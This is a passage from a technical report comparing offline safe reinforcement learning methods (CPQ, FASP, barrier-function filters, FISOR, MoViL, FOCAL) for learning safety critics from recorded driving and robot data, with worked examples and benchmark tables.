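V = (1 − γ)(−1) + γV + δ,

which gives V = −1 + δ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the shift is 100δ, so any δ above 0.01 makes the critic refuse a vehicle that is in no danger at all. At γ = 0.999 the limit is 0.001. Raising γ to detect more distant failures therefore also requires a weaker penalty.

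The false alarm can take many backups to appear, so an engineer who checks the critic early in training may miss it. With δ = 0.02 and a starting value of −1, the parked vehicle's value turns positive only after 69 backups, then settles at 1.

The size of δ depends on how far the policy departs from the data. Under the original rule, the shifts cancel if the policy takes each action as often as the drivers did. If the drivers took one safe action 10% of the time and another 90% of the time, and the policy takes each half the time, the average shift is 1.78α, so an α of 0.006 is enough for a wholly safe state to be refused.

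Downward shifts also accumulate along paths that lead to failure. With γ = 0.99 and M = 25, if the value of the drivers' usual action is lowered by 0.1 at every step, a state from which failure is certain starts to look safe 118 steps before the failure instead of 325. In a safe state, the downward shift stays small because the backup takes the maximum with the current margin.

A designer could avoid the build-up by training two critics. An unpenalised critic trained with expectile learning would supply the backup targets, and a penalised copy would rate proposed actions without feeding its values back into training.

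### Penalising only the actions the data lack

Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue against simply reversing conservative Q-learning, because doing so raises the cost of the policy's actions even when the data support them. Their method, CPQ, first tries to identify which actions the data don't support.

CPQ trains a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each recorded action into a short code and reconstructs the action from that code. Training pushes the codes of recorded actions towards a standard normal distribution. CPQ then samples actions from the current policy. If an action's code is too far from that distribution, CPQ treats the action as unseen and raises its predicted cost. If none of the sampled actions is unseen, the critic trains as usual. The penalty's strength adjusts automatically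 and stops growing once the predicted cost of unseen actions exceeds 1.5 times the allowed limit. When CPQ learns rewards, it counts no reward from actions whose predicted cost is above the limit.

Xu and colleagues call the cost critic "distorted" because the penalty also raises the costs of recorded actions near the edge of the data. Weighing these costs against reward made the policy perform badly in early trials, so they used the critic only for a yes-or-no check. A filter also makes a yes-or-no check, but the distortion affects rare actions near the edge of the data, which may include emergency manoeuvres.

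Later comparisons found both kinds of error. In a test by Tayal and colleagues, a boat had to avoid two obstacles in a river whose current could push it into them. CPQ kept the boat safe in 54% of episodes, compared with 88% for a plain learned barrier function. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports results for CPQ on nine DSRL tasks. CPQ scored a reward of 0 and a cost of 0 on AntCircle, and a normalized cost of 15.3 on a task in which a hopping robot has a speed limit.

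Tao and colleagues' own method, FASP, generates examples to penalise. It scores each recorded state-action pair by the highest discounted cost in the steps that follow it, and labels the pair unsafe if the score exceeds a threshold. A similar autoencoder then generates new pairs. FASP keeps those that a classifier labels unsafe and those that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, which it treats as unfamiliar. It raises the predicted cost of both groups and lowers their predicted reward. The increase in cost is proportional to how common a pair is among the generated examples relative to the recordings, so it never lowers the predicted cost of common actions, but it still accumulates through the backups.

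The labels are based on what the drivers did rather than what they could have done, so if a driver brakes correctly at (1, 2) and then makes a mistake at (0, 1), the correct braking also gets an unsafe label.

FASP stayed within the cost limit on all nine tasks, with an average normalized cost of 0.08 and an average reward of 0.72. FISOR had an average cost of 0.25 and an average reward of 0.48. FASP's higher average reward is spread over most tasks, but its lower average cost comes entirely from AntRun, where Tao and colleagues measured a cost of 2.31 for FISOR. Zheng and colleagues had reported 0.03 for their own run. On the other eight tasks, FISOR's average cost was about 0.01 and FASP's about 0.08.

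Tao and colleagues also varied the threshold. A lower threshold labels state-action pairs unsafe earlier. At 0.5, the warning covers about 14 steps before a failure. At 0.1, their formula gives about 45 steps, though they list 32.

| Threshold | CarCircle reward | CarCircle cost | AntVelocity reward | AntVelocity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.03 | **2.40** | 1.21 | **2.66** |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 | **1.22** |
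| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Costs above the limit are in bold. On AntVelocity, lowering the setting from 0.5 to 0.1 eliminated all of the reward, along with a cost that was already far below the limit. The best setting differed between tasks, and Tao and colleagues found it by running the policies, which a designer with only a fixed dataset can't do.

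### Barrier functions that avoid unfamiliar states

A filter can lead the system into unfamiliar states even with a penalty on unfamiliar actions. Two methods build the penalty into a control barrier function, so that the filter also steers the system away from states the data don't cover.

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) need only safe recordings to train the safety filter in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*. They train a policy to imitate the data, then sample random actions in each recorded state. If the policy gives an action a probability density below a threshold p, they predict the state that action leads to and label that state as one to avoid. They then train the barrier function to separate these states from the recorded ones. They tested the filter in simulation, with 20 runs each of robot navigation from overhead images and driving from a camera in the car. They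 acknowledge that the filter doesn't guarantee the system will stay in familiar states.

The labels can contradict the data. If only 1% of drivers brake at (1, 2), the method may treat braking as unfamiliar and label the next state, (0, 1), as one to avoid. But other drivers may pass through (0, 1) at a steady speed every day, and it is labeled safe in their recordings.

Tabbara and Sibai lower the safety score of such states without labelling them unsafe. With the sign chosen so that the barrier function B is at or below 0 in safe states, their loss has six terms:

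- B should be clearly below 0 in recorded safe states.
- B should be clearly above 0 in recorded unsafe states.
- In transitions that end safely, B should rise no faster than the barrier condition allows.
- In transitions that end in an unsafe state, B should break that condition.
- B should change little between consecutive recorded states.
- B should be higher in the states that randomly sampled actions would lead to, according to a learned model of the system.

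The last term is the penalty. For each recorded safe state, it minimises

τ ln Σ exp(−B(x′)/τ),

where the sum runs over the predicted next states x′. This is a soft maximum of the safety scores −B. As the temperature τ approaches zero, it approaches the ordinary maximum. At τ = 0.7, which they used in both navigation tasks, three next states with B values of −2, 0 and 0 receive about 90%, 5% and 5% of the upward push. The penalty is therefore concentrated on the state that looks safest, where an unfounded approval would do the most harm.

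Conservative Q-learning would also push the recorded next state towards a safer value. Tabbara and Sibai subtract that state's score too, but they detach it, so training treats it as a constant. The penalty then cannot directly make recorded states look safer, which removes the discount that common actions receive in the tabular formula. In the image-based navigation test below, collisions occurred in 46.7% of runs without detachment and 1.3% with it. In a simpler version with known positions, there were no collisions with either filter.

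Their loss has no backup, so the penalty doesn't grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). But the labels describe only the present. Although the vehicle at (0, 2) can't avoid crashing, it hasn't failed yet, so the first term pulls B below 0 there. The navigation tests couldn't reveal this problem because their agent sets its velocity directly. It has no momentum, so every position outside the obstacle is viable.

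### Results with images and with swimming robots

In the image-based task, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting a circular obstacle, using 64 × 64 pixel overhead images. Tabbara and Sibai trained on 3,000 safe and unsafe trajectories. They combined each filter with three controllers and ran each combination 50 times. One controller was hand-written to head for the goal, one imitated all the data, and one imitated only the safe trajectories. They report no unfiltered result for the hand-written controller, so the unfiltered average covers two controllers, while the filtered averages cover three. The right half of the table compares all the filters on the two imitation controllers.

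| Filter | Reached goal, reported average | Collisions, reported average | Reached goal, two imitation controllers | Collisions, two imitation controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 29.0% | 95% | 29% |
| Plain barrier | 60.0% | 14.0% | 73% | 11% |
| Conservative barrier | 79.3% | 1.3% | 90% | 0% |
| In-distribution barrier | 96.0% | 34.7% | 97% | 12% |

The in-distribution barrier more than halved collisions on the same two controllers. The reported averages suggest an increase because the barrier failed with the hand-written controller, which hit the obstacle in 80% of runs and reached the goal in 94%. A run can count as both a success and a collision, so success rates alone don't show that a filter works.

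The conservative barrier had the fewest collisions in both comparisons, but it lowered the imitation controllers' success rate by 5 percentage points. Those controllers had no collisions in 100 filtered runs, though their true collision rate with the filter could still be about 3%.

With known positions, there were no collisions in 500 runs for each combination with either the plain or the conservative barrier, so the penalty did not reduce collisions. The in-distribution barrier let the agent reach the goal in only 5.8% of runs. Tabbara and Sibai explain that the training paths lay close together, so states labelled as unfamiliar from one path overlapped with safe states on another.

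The experiments also included two simulated robots, Swimmer and Hopper, that earn reward for moving forward but must stay below a speed limit. The table shows averages over five controllers learned from the data.

| Filter | Swimmer cost | Swimmer reward | Hopper cost | Hopper reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Plain barrier | 2.34 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Conservative barrier | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
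| In-distribution barrier | 5.10 | 0.39 | 2.23 | 0.35 |

On Swimmer, the conservative barrier increased the number of controllers within the cost limit from two of five to four, with little loss of reward. The remaining controller's cost fell from 2.82 to 1.40. But a good controller mattered more than the filter, since imitating only the safe trajectories, with no filter, gave a cost of 0.12 and a reward of 0.43, both better than the average for the filtered controllers.

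Tabbara and Sibai tested the in-distribution barrier with three thresholds and two network sizes. Its average cost was higher than with no filter on both robots every time, so one unlucky setting doesn't explain its poor results. They also tried labelling every state reached by a random action as unsafe, but this made Swimmer less safe, raising its average cost to between 6.6 and 6.9. A network trained on opposite labels for neighbouring states can't learn a useful boundary, so the filter corrects the wrong actions.

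For the robot tests, Tabbara and Sibai selected the best settings and saved versions of each barrier. They probably judged these by running the robots, in which case an engineer who has only recorded data should expect somewhat worse results.

### Taking the larger of two hazard critics

FISOR and its successor by Keswani and colleagues use the larger value of two hazard critics, which is a milder form of caution and needs no sampled actions. The increase depends on how much the critics disagree, so it shrinks where plentiful data make them agree. In conservative Q-learning, the shift depends on how the policy's choices differ from the drivers'.

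Some evidence suggests that disagreement among safety critics is a useful warning. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) trained a group of critics for a cart balancing a pole. In a typical failure, the critics disagreed strongly before the mistake, and the system switched to its safe controller too late. One example doesn't show how often the critics disagree when nothing goes wrong. The system was also still exploring, so the result may not apply to critics trained on a fixed dataset.

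This caution can also build up. If the average increase of 0.56 standard deviations recurs at every backup with γ = 0.99, the method will reject a wholly safe state once the standard deviation of the critics' errors exceeds about 0.018. In FISOR the expectile adds a bias in the opposite direction, so the two partly cancel. Changing one of these settings without the other can therefore shift the boundary in either direction.

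### Do penalties shrink the safe set?

Tayal and colleagues object that penalties for unfamiliar states often produce barriers that substantially underestimate the true safe region. Their reasoning is sound because a penalty responds to missing data, and an unfamiliar state can still be safe. Tabbara and Sibai's own plots show that the penalty makes the barrier more conservative, and FASP's zero reward at the lowest threshold shows that this conservatism can leave a policy with no reward.

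The objection has less support in published results when the penalty is moderate. In Tayal and colleagues' test with a ground vehicle, the conservative barrier had a safe-set volume of 90.9%, larger than the plain barrier's 81.9% and only slightly below the 92.6% of their own method, V-OCBF. They measured this volume by running the filtered vehicle from many starting states, so it reflects where the whole controller stays safe, and the region the barrier itself approves may be smaller. The conservative barrier also reached the goal more often than the plain one in the image-based navigation test. A penalty can enlarge the region in which the system operates safely if it keeps the filter away from states where its corrections are unreliable.

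The vehicle test was also an easy case for penalties. Its training data came from 1,500 runs with random steering, starting from points spread evenly over the whole state space, so few states were unfamiliar. Ordinary driving records would leave many more safe states without data, so a penalty of the same strength could exclude far more of the safe set.

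## Learning the safe set one step at a time

FISOR and most of the penalty methods use a single number to summarise everything that may follow a state. The expectile, the discount and any penalty each shift that number, and the critic misclassifies the state when the shift changes the number's sign. Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL; Wang and Zhang, November 2026) replaces the number with a series of yes-or-no classifications. The first classifier finds the states from which the system can stay safe for one more step, the second does the same for two steps, and so on until the set stops shrinking.

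### The recursion

MoViL starts with the set K₀, which contains every state that doesn't violate the safety constraint. Each layer of the method then produces a smaller set:

Kₖ₊₁ = the states in Kₖ from which some action leads to a state in Kₖ.

Kₖ therefore contains the states from which the system can stay safe for at least the next k steps. Wang and Zhang prove that the states that belong to Kₖ for every k are exactly the viable ones if the dynamics are continuous, the set of safe states is closed, and the set of actions is closed and bounded. The labels are always 0 or 1, so they don't shrink with distance from the failure as discounted values do.

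The recursion comes from viability theory, a branch of control theory. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) describes the classical version, the Saint-Pierre algorithm, and applies it to a small model of the climate and the economy. The user supplies the system's equations and a grid, and the algorithm deletes each grid point from which no control leads close to a surviving point. Because "close" is enough, the result usually includes some points that aren't viable, though fewer as the grid gets finer. *Approximating Viability Kernels With Support Vector Machines* trains a classifier at each step and gives conditions under which the result converges to the true viable set.

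MoViL takes next states from recordings instead of equations, so when actions are missing from the recordings, it tends to label safe states as unsafe. A coarse grid in the classical algorithm causes the opposite error, labeling unsafe states as safe.

### Three layers of the braking example

The exact same state seldom recurs in real recordings, so MoViL trains a network to estimate the share of actions recorded in states like s that lead into the previous set without a violation. It keeps s if this share is at least a threshold, p_min.

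Suppose 20% of drivers brake in each state at speed 2 and the rest hold their speed. At speed 1, half brake and half hold, and parked vehicles stay parked. With exact shares and p_min = 0.1, the first layer removes (0, 2), where both actions end past the wall. In the second layer, the share of drivers at (2, 2) whose next state is still in the set falls from 100% to 20%, because holding speed there leads to (0, 2). The state stays because 20% is above p_min. Nothing else changes, and the 20 remaining states are exactly the viable ones.

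The table shows what happens with p_min = 0.3.

| State | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0%, removed | – | – |
| (1, 2) | 20%, removed | – | – |
| (2, 2) | 100% | 20%, removed | – |
| (3, 2) | 100% | 20%, removed | – |
| (4, 2) | 100% | 100% | 20%, removed |
| (5, 2) | 100% | 100% | 20%, removed |
| (6, 2) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fourth layer also removes (6, 2). The first layer makes only one unjustified removal, (1, 2), but this takes away the successful outcome of holding speed at (3, 2). The false alarms then spread until the method rejects every state at speed 2.

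### Training a layer

Each layer is an ordinary classification problem, because the previous set stays frozen while the new network trains. The steps are:

1. Label each recorded transition 1 if it causes no violation and its next state belongs to the previous set, and 0 otherwise.
2. Train a network H(s) to predict the label Y from the starting state alone, by minimising −[τ Y ln H + (1 − τ)(1 − Y) ln(1 − H)].
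3. Correct the network's output so that it estimates the share of successful transitions, using trajectories set aside for this purpose.
4. Remove the states whose corrected share is below p_min.
5. Put back any removed state that starts a recorded safe stretch of at least k steps, where k is the number of the layer.

The loss in the second step is a weighted cross-entropy. Wang and Zhang use τ = 0.995, so a successful transition counts 199 times as much as a failed one, and rare successes still affect training. The weighting also inflates the output. In a state where 10% of the recorded actions succeed, the output that minimizes the loss is about 0.96.

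The third step, calibration, removes this inflation. It subtracts ln(τ/(1 − τ)) from the output's log-odds, then adds one offset fitted to the held-out trajectories. p_min then refers to the same share of actions for any τ. In FISOR, τ and the failure label together determine the required share, which is about 74% at its usual settings. In MoViL, the user chooses the share directly, and Wang and Zhang chose 10%.

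MoViL also keeps failures from adding up over a series of difficult steps. In the earlier example, where 80% of drivers braked at (1, 2) and again at (0, 1), FISOR's critic rejected (1, 2) because it combined the failures in both states. MoViL reduces the result for (0, 1) to the label "safe" before it evaluates (1, 2), so each state only has to meet the threshold on its own.

The recursion stops when the share of held-out states that pass hardly changes over several layers. In the car test described below, the share had to stay within half a percentage point over a window of eight layers, for five checks in a row. This rule could stop the recursion too early in a system that loses states slowly. If each layer removed 0.05% of the held-out states, the share would change by only 0.35 percentage points over a window, and the recursion would stop even if the next 80 layers would remove another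 4%. On the benchmark tasks, Wang and Zhang also set a limit of 100 layers, so a state from which failure is certain but more than 100 steps away can remain in the final set.

Two more networks then learn to score actions. They train on recorded actions, each labeled 1 if it led into the second-to-last set without a violation. MoViL uses the lower of their two scores.

### Why a wrong removal is worse than a wrong approval

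A removed state can't return in a later layer, because each set is a subset of the one before. Removing a state also lowers the shares of the states that lead to it, as the table showed. If MoViL wrongly keeps a state, it classifies that state again in every later layer. For example, if the first network wrongly keeps (0, 2), holding speed at (2, 2) looks acceptable for a while. But every recording from (0, 2) still has the label 0, so the next network will probably remove (0, 2), and the layer after that can correct the mistake at (2, 2).

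This correction depends on recordings that start in the wrongly approved state. If no recorded transition starts at (0, 2), the state has no labels in any layer, and each new network has to extrapolate. The networks have similar designs and training data, so they could make the same mistake every time.

The fifth step protects against wrong removals. If one driver braked at (1, 2) and again at (0, 1) and then stayed parked, this step would keep (1, 2) in the set for as many layers as the recording has safe steps, even with p_min = 0.3. Similar recordings would protect the other viable states at speed 2. If no safe stretch lasted longer than five steps, the protection would end and the removals would begin at layer 6.

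Only recorded states are protected from removal from the safe set. A neighbouring state that isn't in the dataset can still be removed, even though the chance of reaching the target safely from it may be just as good.

### When the learned set is correct

Wang and Zhang prove a theorem about deterministic systems. Take a set C of safe states, and suppose that in each of them the behaviour policy has at least a probability α of choosing an action that keeps the system in C. Suppose also that the corrected network output is never more than ε₋ below the true share and never more than ε₊ above it. If

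ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋,

then every layer keeps all of C and contains only states from which the system can stay safe for that layer's number of steps.

The left inequality prevents unsafe approvals. A state with no safe continuation has a true share of 0, so the network gives it at most ε₊, which is below the threshold. The right inequality prevents false alarms in C, because the network gives every state in that set at least α − ε₋.

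For example, suppose that at least 20% of drivers take a saving action wherever one is needed, and that the network is never wrong by more than 5 percentage points. Then any p_min above 0.05 and at most 0.15 works, including 0.1. If only 8% of drivers take the saving action, p_min would have to be above 0.05 and at most 0.03, which is impossible. The designer would have to choose between the two errors, get a more accurate network, or record more saving actions.

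The difficult assumption is that the error limits hold in every state that the previous layer kept, including states far from any recording. Calibration can't guarantee this because it fits a single offset to all the held-out data, which can correct the average error while leaving a large error in one region.

### What changes when outcomes are random

The theorem doesn't cover random systems, where the threshold has a different effect. In the earlier example where every driver brakes at (1, 2) and the brakes slip 20% of the time, the share of successful transitions is 80%, so MoViL keeps the state. With p_min = 0.1, it would keep the state even if the brakes slipped 90% of the time.

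The action networks only partly solve this problem. On the benchmarks, Wang and Zhang require a score of at least 0.99, so braking at (1, 2), which scores 0.8, would fail. But holding speed at (3, 2) always leads to (1, 2), which is in the set, so it would score 1. MoViL would therefore accept the action that takes the vehicle into danger and reject braking only one step later, when every option is risky.

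Turning each result into a yes or no avoids FISOR's accumulation of false alarms, but it also discards accumulated risk. If a system has a 5% chance of failure at every step, its chance of lasting 100 steps is about 0.6%, yet 95% of its transitions succeed in every layer. Protection can make this worse, because a recorded stretch may have been safe only by luck.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses a similar backward recursion on recorded data, but certifies sets in which the system can remain for N steps with a specified probability. This requires the stronger assumption that the system's transition probabilities are linear in a set of features.

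### The comparison with a grid solution

Wang and Zhang also tested MoViL in the simulated-car experiment that supplied the earlier figures for FISOR and FVI. The vehicle is a Dubins car, which moves at constant speed (here 1) and can only steer, and the obstacle has a radius of 0.8. They used the grid solution, which covers two position variables and the heading with 91 × 91 × 40 points, only for evaluation.

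MoViL and FISOR learned from the same 200,000 transitions. These came from trajectories of at most 64 steps, which started either at points spread evenly across the state space or near the obstacle. Steering was either random or as sharp as possible. The third method, El-Hajj and colleagues' FVI, uses the car's equations to try a range of controls from each sampled state.

The evaluation used 60,000 states, half spread over the whole area and half in a ring around the obstacle. Overlap is the number of states that both the method and the grid classify as safe, divided by the number that at least one of them classifies as safe. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

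| Method | Overlap | Unsafe approvals | False alarms | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

Unsafe approvals are reported as a share of the unsafe states, and false alarms as a share of the safe ones. These rates and the overlaps imply that only about 9% of the test states were unsafe. MoViL therefore made roughly two dozen unsafe approvals and more than 300 false alarms per run, while FISOR made no unsafe approvals and about 3,000 false alarms. MoViL has the highest overlap, but an engineer who would accept many false alarms to avoid one crash might still prefer FISOR. Raising MoViL's threshold might remove its unsafe approvals with fewer false alarms than FISOR, but the car test used only p_min = 0.1.

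The difference between MoViL and FVI is too small to rank them. It is about the same as the standard deviation of MoViL's overlap across seeds, which was 0.25 percentage points. The grid also has errors. If it covers the same 6 × 6 area as the test states, its points are about 0.07 apart, two thirds of the distance the car travels in one step.

The theoretical support for FVI's accuracy is also incomplete. FVI's backup is exact, but El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether the method still converges when a neural network has to fit the result after each update. MoViL avoids this question because its targets stay fixed while a layer trains.

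MoViL's overlap passed 99% by the eighth layer and levelled off at about the tenth. Unsafe approvals fell sharply with each early layer, while false alarms stayed low throughout. The overlap levelled off at that point because of the car's turning circle, which has a radius of 1 at full steering. A car heading straight for the obstacle's centre has to start turning about 1.5 from the centre, and it then passes closest to the obstacle about ten steps later. A car that turns too late hits the obstacle within about ten steps, so later layers have few states left to remove. The recursion stopped after 20 layers in one run and 23 in the other two.

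This was a favourable test for learning from recordings because the dataset included many states near the obstacle and many of the sharpest turns, so the saving actions were well represented. The result shows that MoViL can recover an accurate boundary from data with good coverage, but the test did not examine how the networks behave where the saving action is missing.

### Why FISOR rejected so many safe states

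FISOR's false alarms are more likely to come from its expectile, which requires a large share of the recorded actions to be safe, than from its discounted values, which Wang and Zhang blame. Discounting an avoid value makes approval more likely. This explanation is an inference, and no published experiment has tested it on this car. A car at the edge of the viable set has to steer as sharply as possible for about ten steps. Suppose that half of the recorded actions were at a steering limit, divided equally between left and right. In most states near the edge, only one direction works, so about a quarter of the recorded actions would be the necessary turn. This is well above MoViL's threshold of 10% but far below FISOR's 74%. FISOR would therefore approve only states far enough from the obstacle for most of the recorded steering to be safe.

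Other results support the direction of this effect. Zheng and colleagues found that a lower τ shrank FISOR's approved region in their navigation example. Tayal and colleagues explain that a barrier function fitted to the average recorded action reflects how safely the drivers acted instead of how safely they could have acted, so its safe set is overly conservative. *EpiFlow* (2026), another offline safety method, makes the same point about its value function. In its test with a simulated boat, the plain average, τ = 0.5, gave the lowest safety rate of any setting, so a cautious value function doesn't guarantee a safe policy.

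Two other features of FISOR could have contributed. First, it uses the larger of two hazard estimates, which raises the values. Second, its standard labels are −1 and 25, which matters if Wang and Zhang used them. The network's output can't jump from −1 to 25 at the boundary, so it rises across a strip around the boundary. If it rises evenly, it passes 0 after 1/26 of the rise, and almost the whole strip would count as unsafe.

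An experimenter could separate these causes by retraining FISOR on the same recordings with several values of τ, then repeating the test with a single hazard estimate and with graded labels. If the expectile is the main cause, false alarms should fall as τ rises.

### Tests of the components

Wang and Zhang ran their remaining tests on benchmark tasks with no grid solution, so they measured the reward and cost of the finished policy instead of the accuracy of the learned set. That policy imitates the best low-cost trajectories. If the action networks reject its proposed action, it switches to the candidate action with the lowest predicted cost.

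In tests on eight robot tasks, removing only calibration raised the cost but left the average reward about the same. Removing only the protection of recorded safe stretches raised the cost more and also lowered the reward.

Removing protection should make the critic more cautious, so the likely explanation for the second result is that false alarms trigger the fallback more often. Refusing a safe action can reduce safety if the replacement is worse. When Wang and Zhang used the fallback for every action, the policy earned much less reward and had a higher cost than the full method.

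The tests of p_min fit this explanation. On DroneCircle, where a simulated drone flies around a circle, raising p_min from 0.005 to 0.2 greatly reduced the cost but also lowered the reward. At 0.3, the cost rose again while the reward kept falling. On CarCircle, the reward was stable up to 0.1, then declined with little reduction in cost. On a driving task with dense traffic, p_min hardly mattered. Wang and Zhang chose 0.1 as a compromise, but they could compare the settings only by running the policies. A designer with only recordings would have to estimate how often drivers take the saving action and how accurate the network is, then use the theorem's two inequalities as a guide.

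Changing τ had little effect on reward, as expected if calibration works, although the cost varied on one of the three tasks.

In the last test, Wang and Zhang trained the state and action classifiers on between 25% and 100% of the data, and reward and cost stayed fairly stable on all three tasks. However, they still trained the imitation policy and the cost critic on the full dataset, and the imitation policy's average cost was within the limit on the robot tasks even without the classifiers. A worse classifier might have had little visible effect. As with FISOR, a test on less data doesn't show what happens when the saving action is missing entirely. A more demanding test would delete all the hard turns near the obstacle from the Dubins car recordings and count both kinds of error against the grid.

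## Acting on the critic without leaving the data

A controller that uses the critic visits different states from the drivers who supplied the recordings. The critic's measured accuracy is an average over the states those drivers visited, so a critic can be accurate on the dataset and still fail in use.

Suppose careful drivers are seldom two metres from the wall at speed 2, so (2, 2) makes up one in 1,000 recorded states. The critic wrongly rates holding speed there as safe and makes no other mistakes, so its error rate on the dataset is at most 0.1%. A new controller is designed to arrive quickly, so it holds speed 2 for as long as the critic rates that as safe. From (6, 2) it goes to (4, 2), then (2, 2), then (0, 2), and hits the wall. Every run from (6, 2) ends this way, because driving fast leads to the states that careful drivers avoid.

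A safety filter's corrections also change which states the system visits. If the filter brakes much harder than the drivers in the dataset did, the car may skid, and the dataset may contain no skids. Keswani and colleagues count this shift among the main difficulties of turning a critic into a policy.

Whether an approved action is safe also depends on later actions. The avoid value is calculated assuming the best available actions from the next state onwards, so state (1, 2) is safe only if the vehicle brakes there and again at (0, 1). The system therefore has to consult the critic at every step and be able to produce the action that keeps the vehicle safe. Designers can train a new policy with the critic, correct an existing controller, or check individual actions and replace those that fail.

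### Training a policy with FISOR's rule

FISOR's policy imitates recorded actions but gives some of them more weight than others. The weight depends on the critic's verdict on the state:

- If V(s) ≤ 0, an action with Q(s, a) > 0 gets weight 0. Any other action gets exp(α₁A_r), where A_r is the amount by which the action's estimated reward exceeds the estimate for the state.
- If V(s) > 0, every action gets exp(−α₂A_h), where A_h = Q(s, a) − V(s).

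The policy therefore increases reward in states that the critic accepts and reduces hazard everywhere else. The constants α₁ and α₂ set how strongly it favors better actions. Zheng and colleagues prove that the ideal policy's probability of taking each action is proportional to the drivers' probability of taking it times this weight. An action that no driver would take therefore still has zero probability, however good the critics' estimates for it are.

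This rule can make false alarms less harmful. Suppose 20% of drivers brake at (1, 2) and the rest hold their speed and crash. With FISOR's usual settings, the critic gives the state a value of about 7 and wrongly rejects it. Braking has a hazard of −1, so its A_h is −8, while holding speed has a hazard of 25 and an A_h of 18. Even an α₂ of 0.1 raises the share of braking from 20% to 77%, and with α₂ = 1 the policy almost always brakes. The false alarm lowers reward, because the policy ignores the goal in rejected states, but it doesn't cause a crash.

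Zheng and colleagues tested the policy on six tasks in which a simulated car presses buttons, pushes objects or drives to a goal. In one variant they set the weight to zero in all rejected states. In another they replaced the policy's diffusion model with a Gaussian policy. A diffusion model is a network that builds an action by gradually removing noise, while a Gaussian policy spreads its actions around a single mean. The table gives normalized costs, with those above the limit in bold.

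| Task | Full FISOR | No training in rejected states | Gaussian policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | **4.61** | 0.72 |
| CarButton2 | 0.58 | **6.53** | **1.73** |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 0.86 | **1.21** |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | **3.10** | **4.45** |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | **4.00** | **2.71** |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | **5.46** | **2.82** |

A policy that isn't trained in rejected states never learns how to recover from them. When it reaches one, it extrapolates from safer states, where it learned to seek reward. The critic also rejects many viable states, so this variant discards recoveries that would have worked.

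The Gaussian results show that a policy can leave the data even if it trains only on recorded actions. If half of the drivers swerve left around an obstacle and half swerve right, the average action is to drive straight into it. A diffusion model can represent the two swerves separately. *EpiFlow* found a similar effect on a simulated boat with its own critic, which supported both safe and very unsafe policies. A policy trained by weighted imitation had a mean episode cost of 18.56, while a diffusion policy and a flow policy, which also turns noise into actions, both had a cost of 0.

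### FOCAL and the effect of critic errors

FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, keeps FISOR's critic but drops the exponential weights, which they argue amplify errors. The weight is exp(A/T), where A is the estimated advantage and T is a constant called the temperature. Overestimating A by T multiplies the weight by about 2.7, and overestimating it by 3T multiplies the weight by about 20. A few actions with overestimated advantages can then dominate training.

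They derive the size of this effect for normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The ratio of the weight's standard deviation to the error-free weight grows exponentially with σ²/T². The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean weight is √(exp(σ²/T²) − 1), which is about 1.3 when σ = T and 7.3 when σ = 2T. Software usually caps the weights to limit this, but then all actions whose weights reach the cap count equally in training the policy.

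FOCAL generates an action close to the recorded one, then uses the critic to adjust it, increasing estimated reward in accepted states and reducing estimated hazard in rejected ones. A penalty on the squared distance from the recorded action keeps the adjustment small. In accepted states, FOCAL also excludes recorded actions that the critic rates as unsafe, so the policy doesn't learn to imitate them.

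Keswani and colleagues prove that the variance of FOCAL's update is at most a constant times the variance of the critic's error. This doesn't prove that FOCAL has the smaller variance in practice, because the constant can be large and their formula for exponential weights omits the cap that FISOR's software uses. Their experiment on AntVelocity and DroneCircle is more direct evidence. When they put capped exponential weights into FOCAL and left the rest unchanged, the cost varied more during training and crossed the limit several times, while the original version stayed below it.

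The nudge creates a different risk because it moves the action away from the recorded data. Suppose the learned hazard rises from −1 to 25 across a tenth of the action range, a slope of 260 per unit. Moving the action by 0.01 could then raise its hazard by 2.6, from −1 to 1.6. Keswani and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for the actions FOCAL aims at during training, but the bound doesn't apply to the actions FOCAL generates in use.

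FOCAL therefore checks its actions again at run time. It generates 16 candidates, discards those with Q above 0 and executes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If it discards all 16, it executes the one with the lowest hazard. FOCAL generates each candidate from a random code multiplied by −V, with the multiplier limited to between 0.1 and 1, so the candidates vary less as V approaches 0.

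On two of four test tasks, the cost was zero with or without this adjustment. On CarGoal1, it was 0.80 with the adjustment and between 1.36 and 1.63 with fixed scales of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. On DroneRun, it was 0.58 with the adjustment and between 0.80 and 1.33 with the fixed scales. The smallest fixed scale wasn't the safest on either task, perhaps because nearly identical candidates are likely to be all safe or all unsafe. These rankings are uncertain because FOCAL's cost had a standard deviation across training runs of 0.33 on CarGoal1 and 0.38 on DroneRun.

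FOCAL is also faster, because it generates an action in one pass instead of removing noise repeatedly. Running a simulated walking robot for a thousand time steps took 1.43 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 seconds with FISOR. At about 18 milliseconds a step, FISOR would be too slow on the same hardware for a robot that needs 100 decisions a second.

### One value for reward and safety

FISOR and FOCAL both switch objectives where V crosses 0, so a small critic error near the boundary can change what the policy tries to do. *EpiFlow* avoids the switch by adding a reward target z to the state. In this report's sign convention, its value is

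V(s, z) = min over policies of max{ z − return, worst discounted failure margin }.

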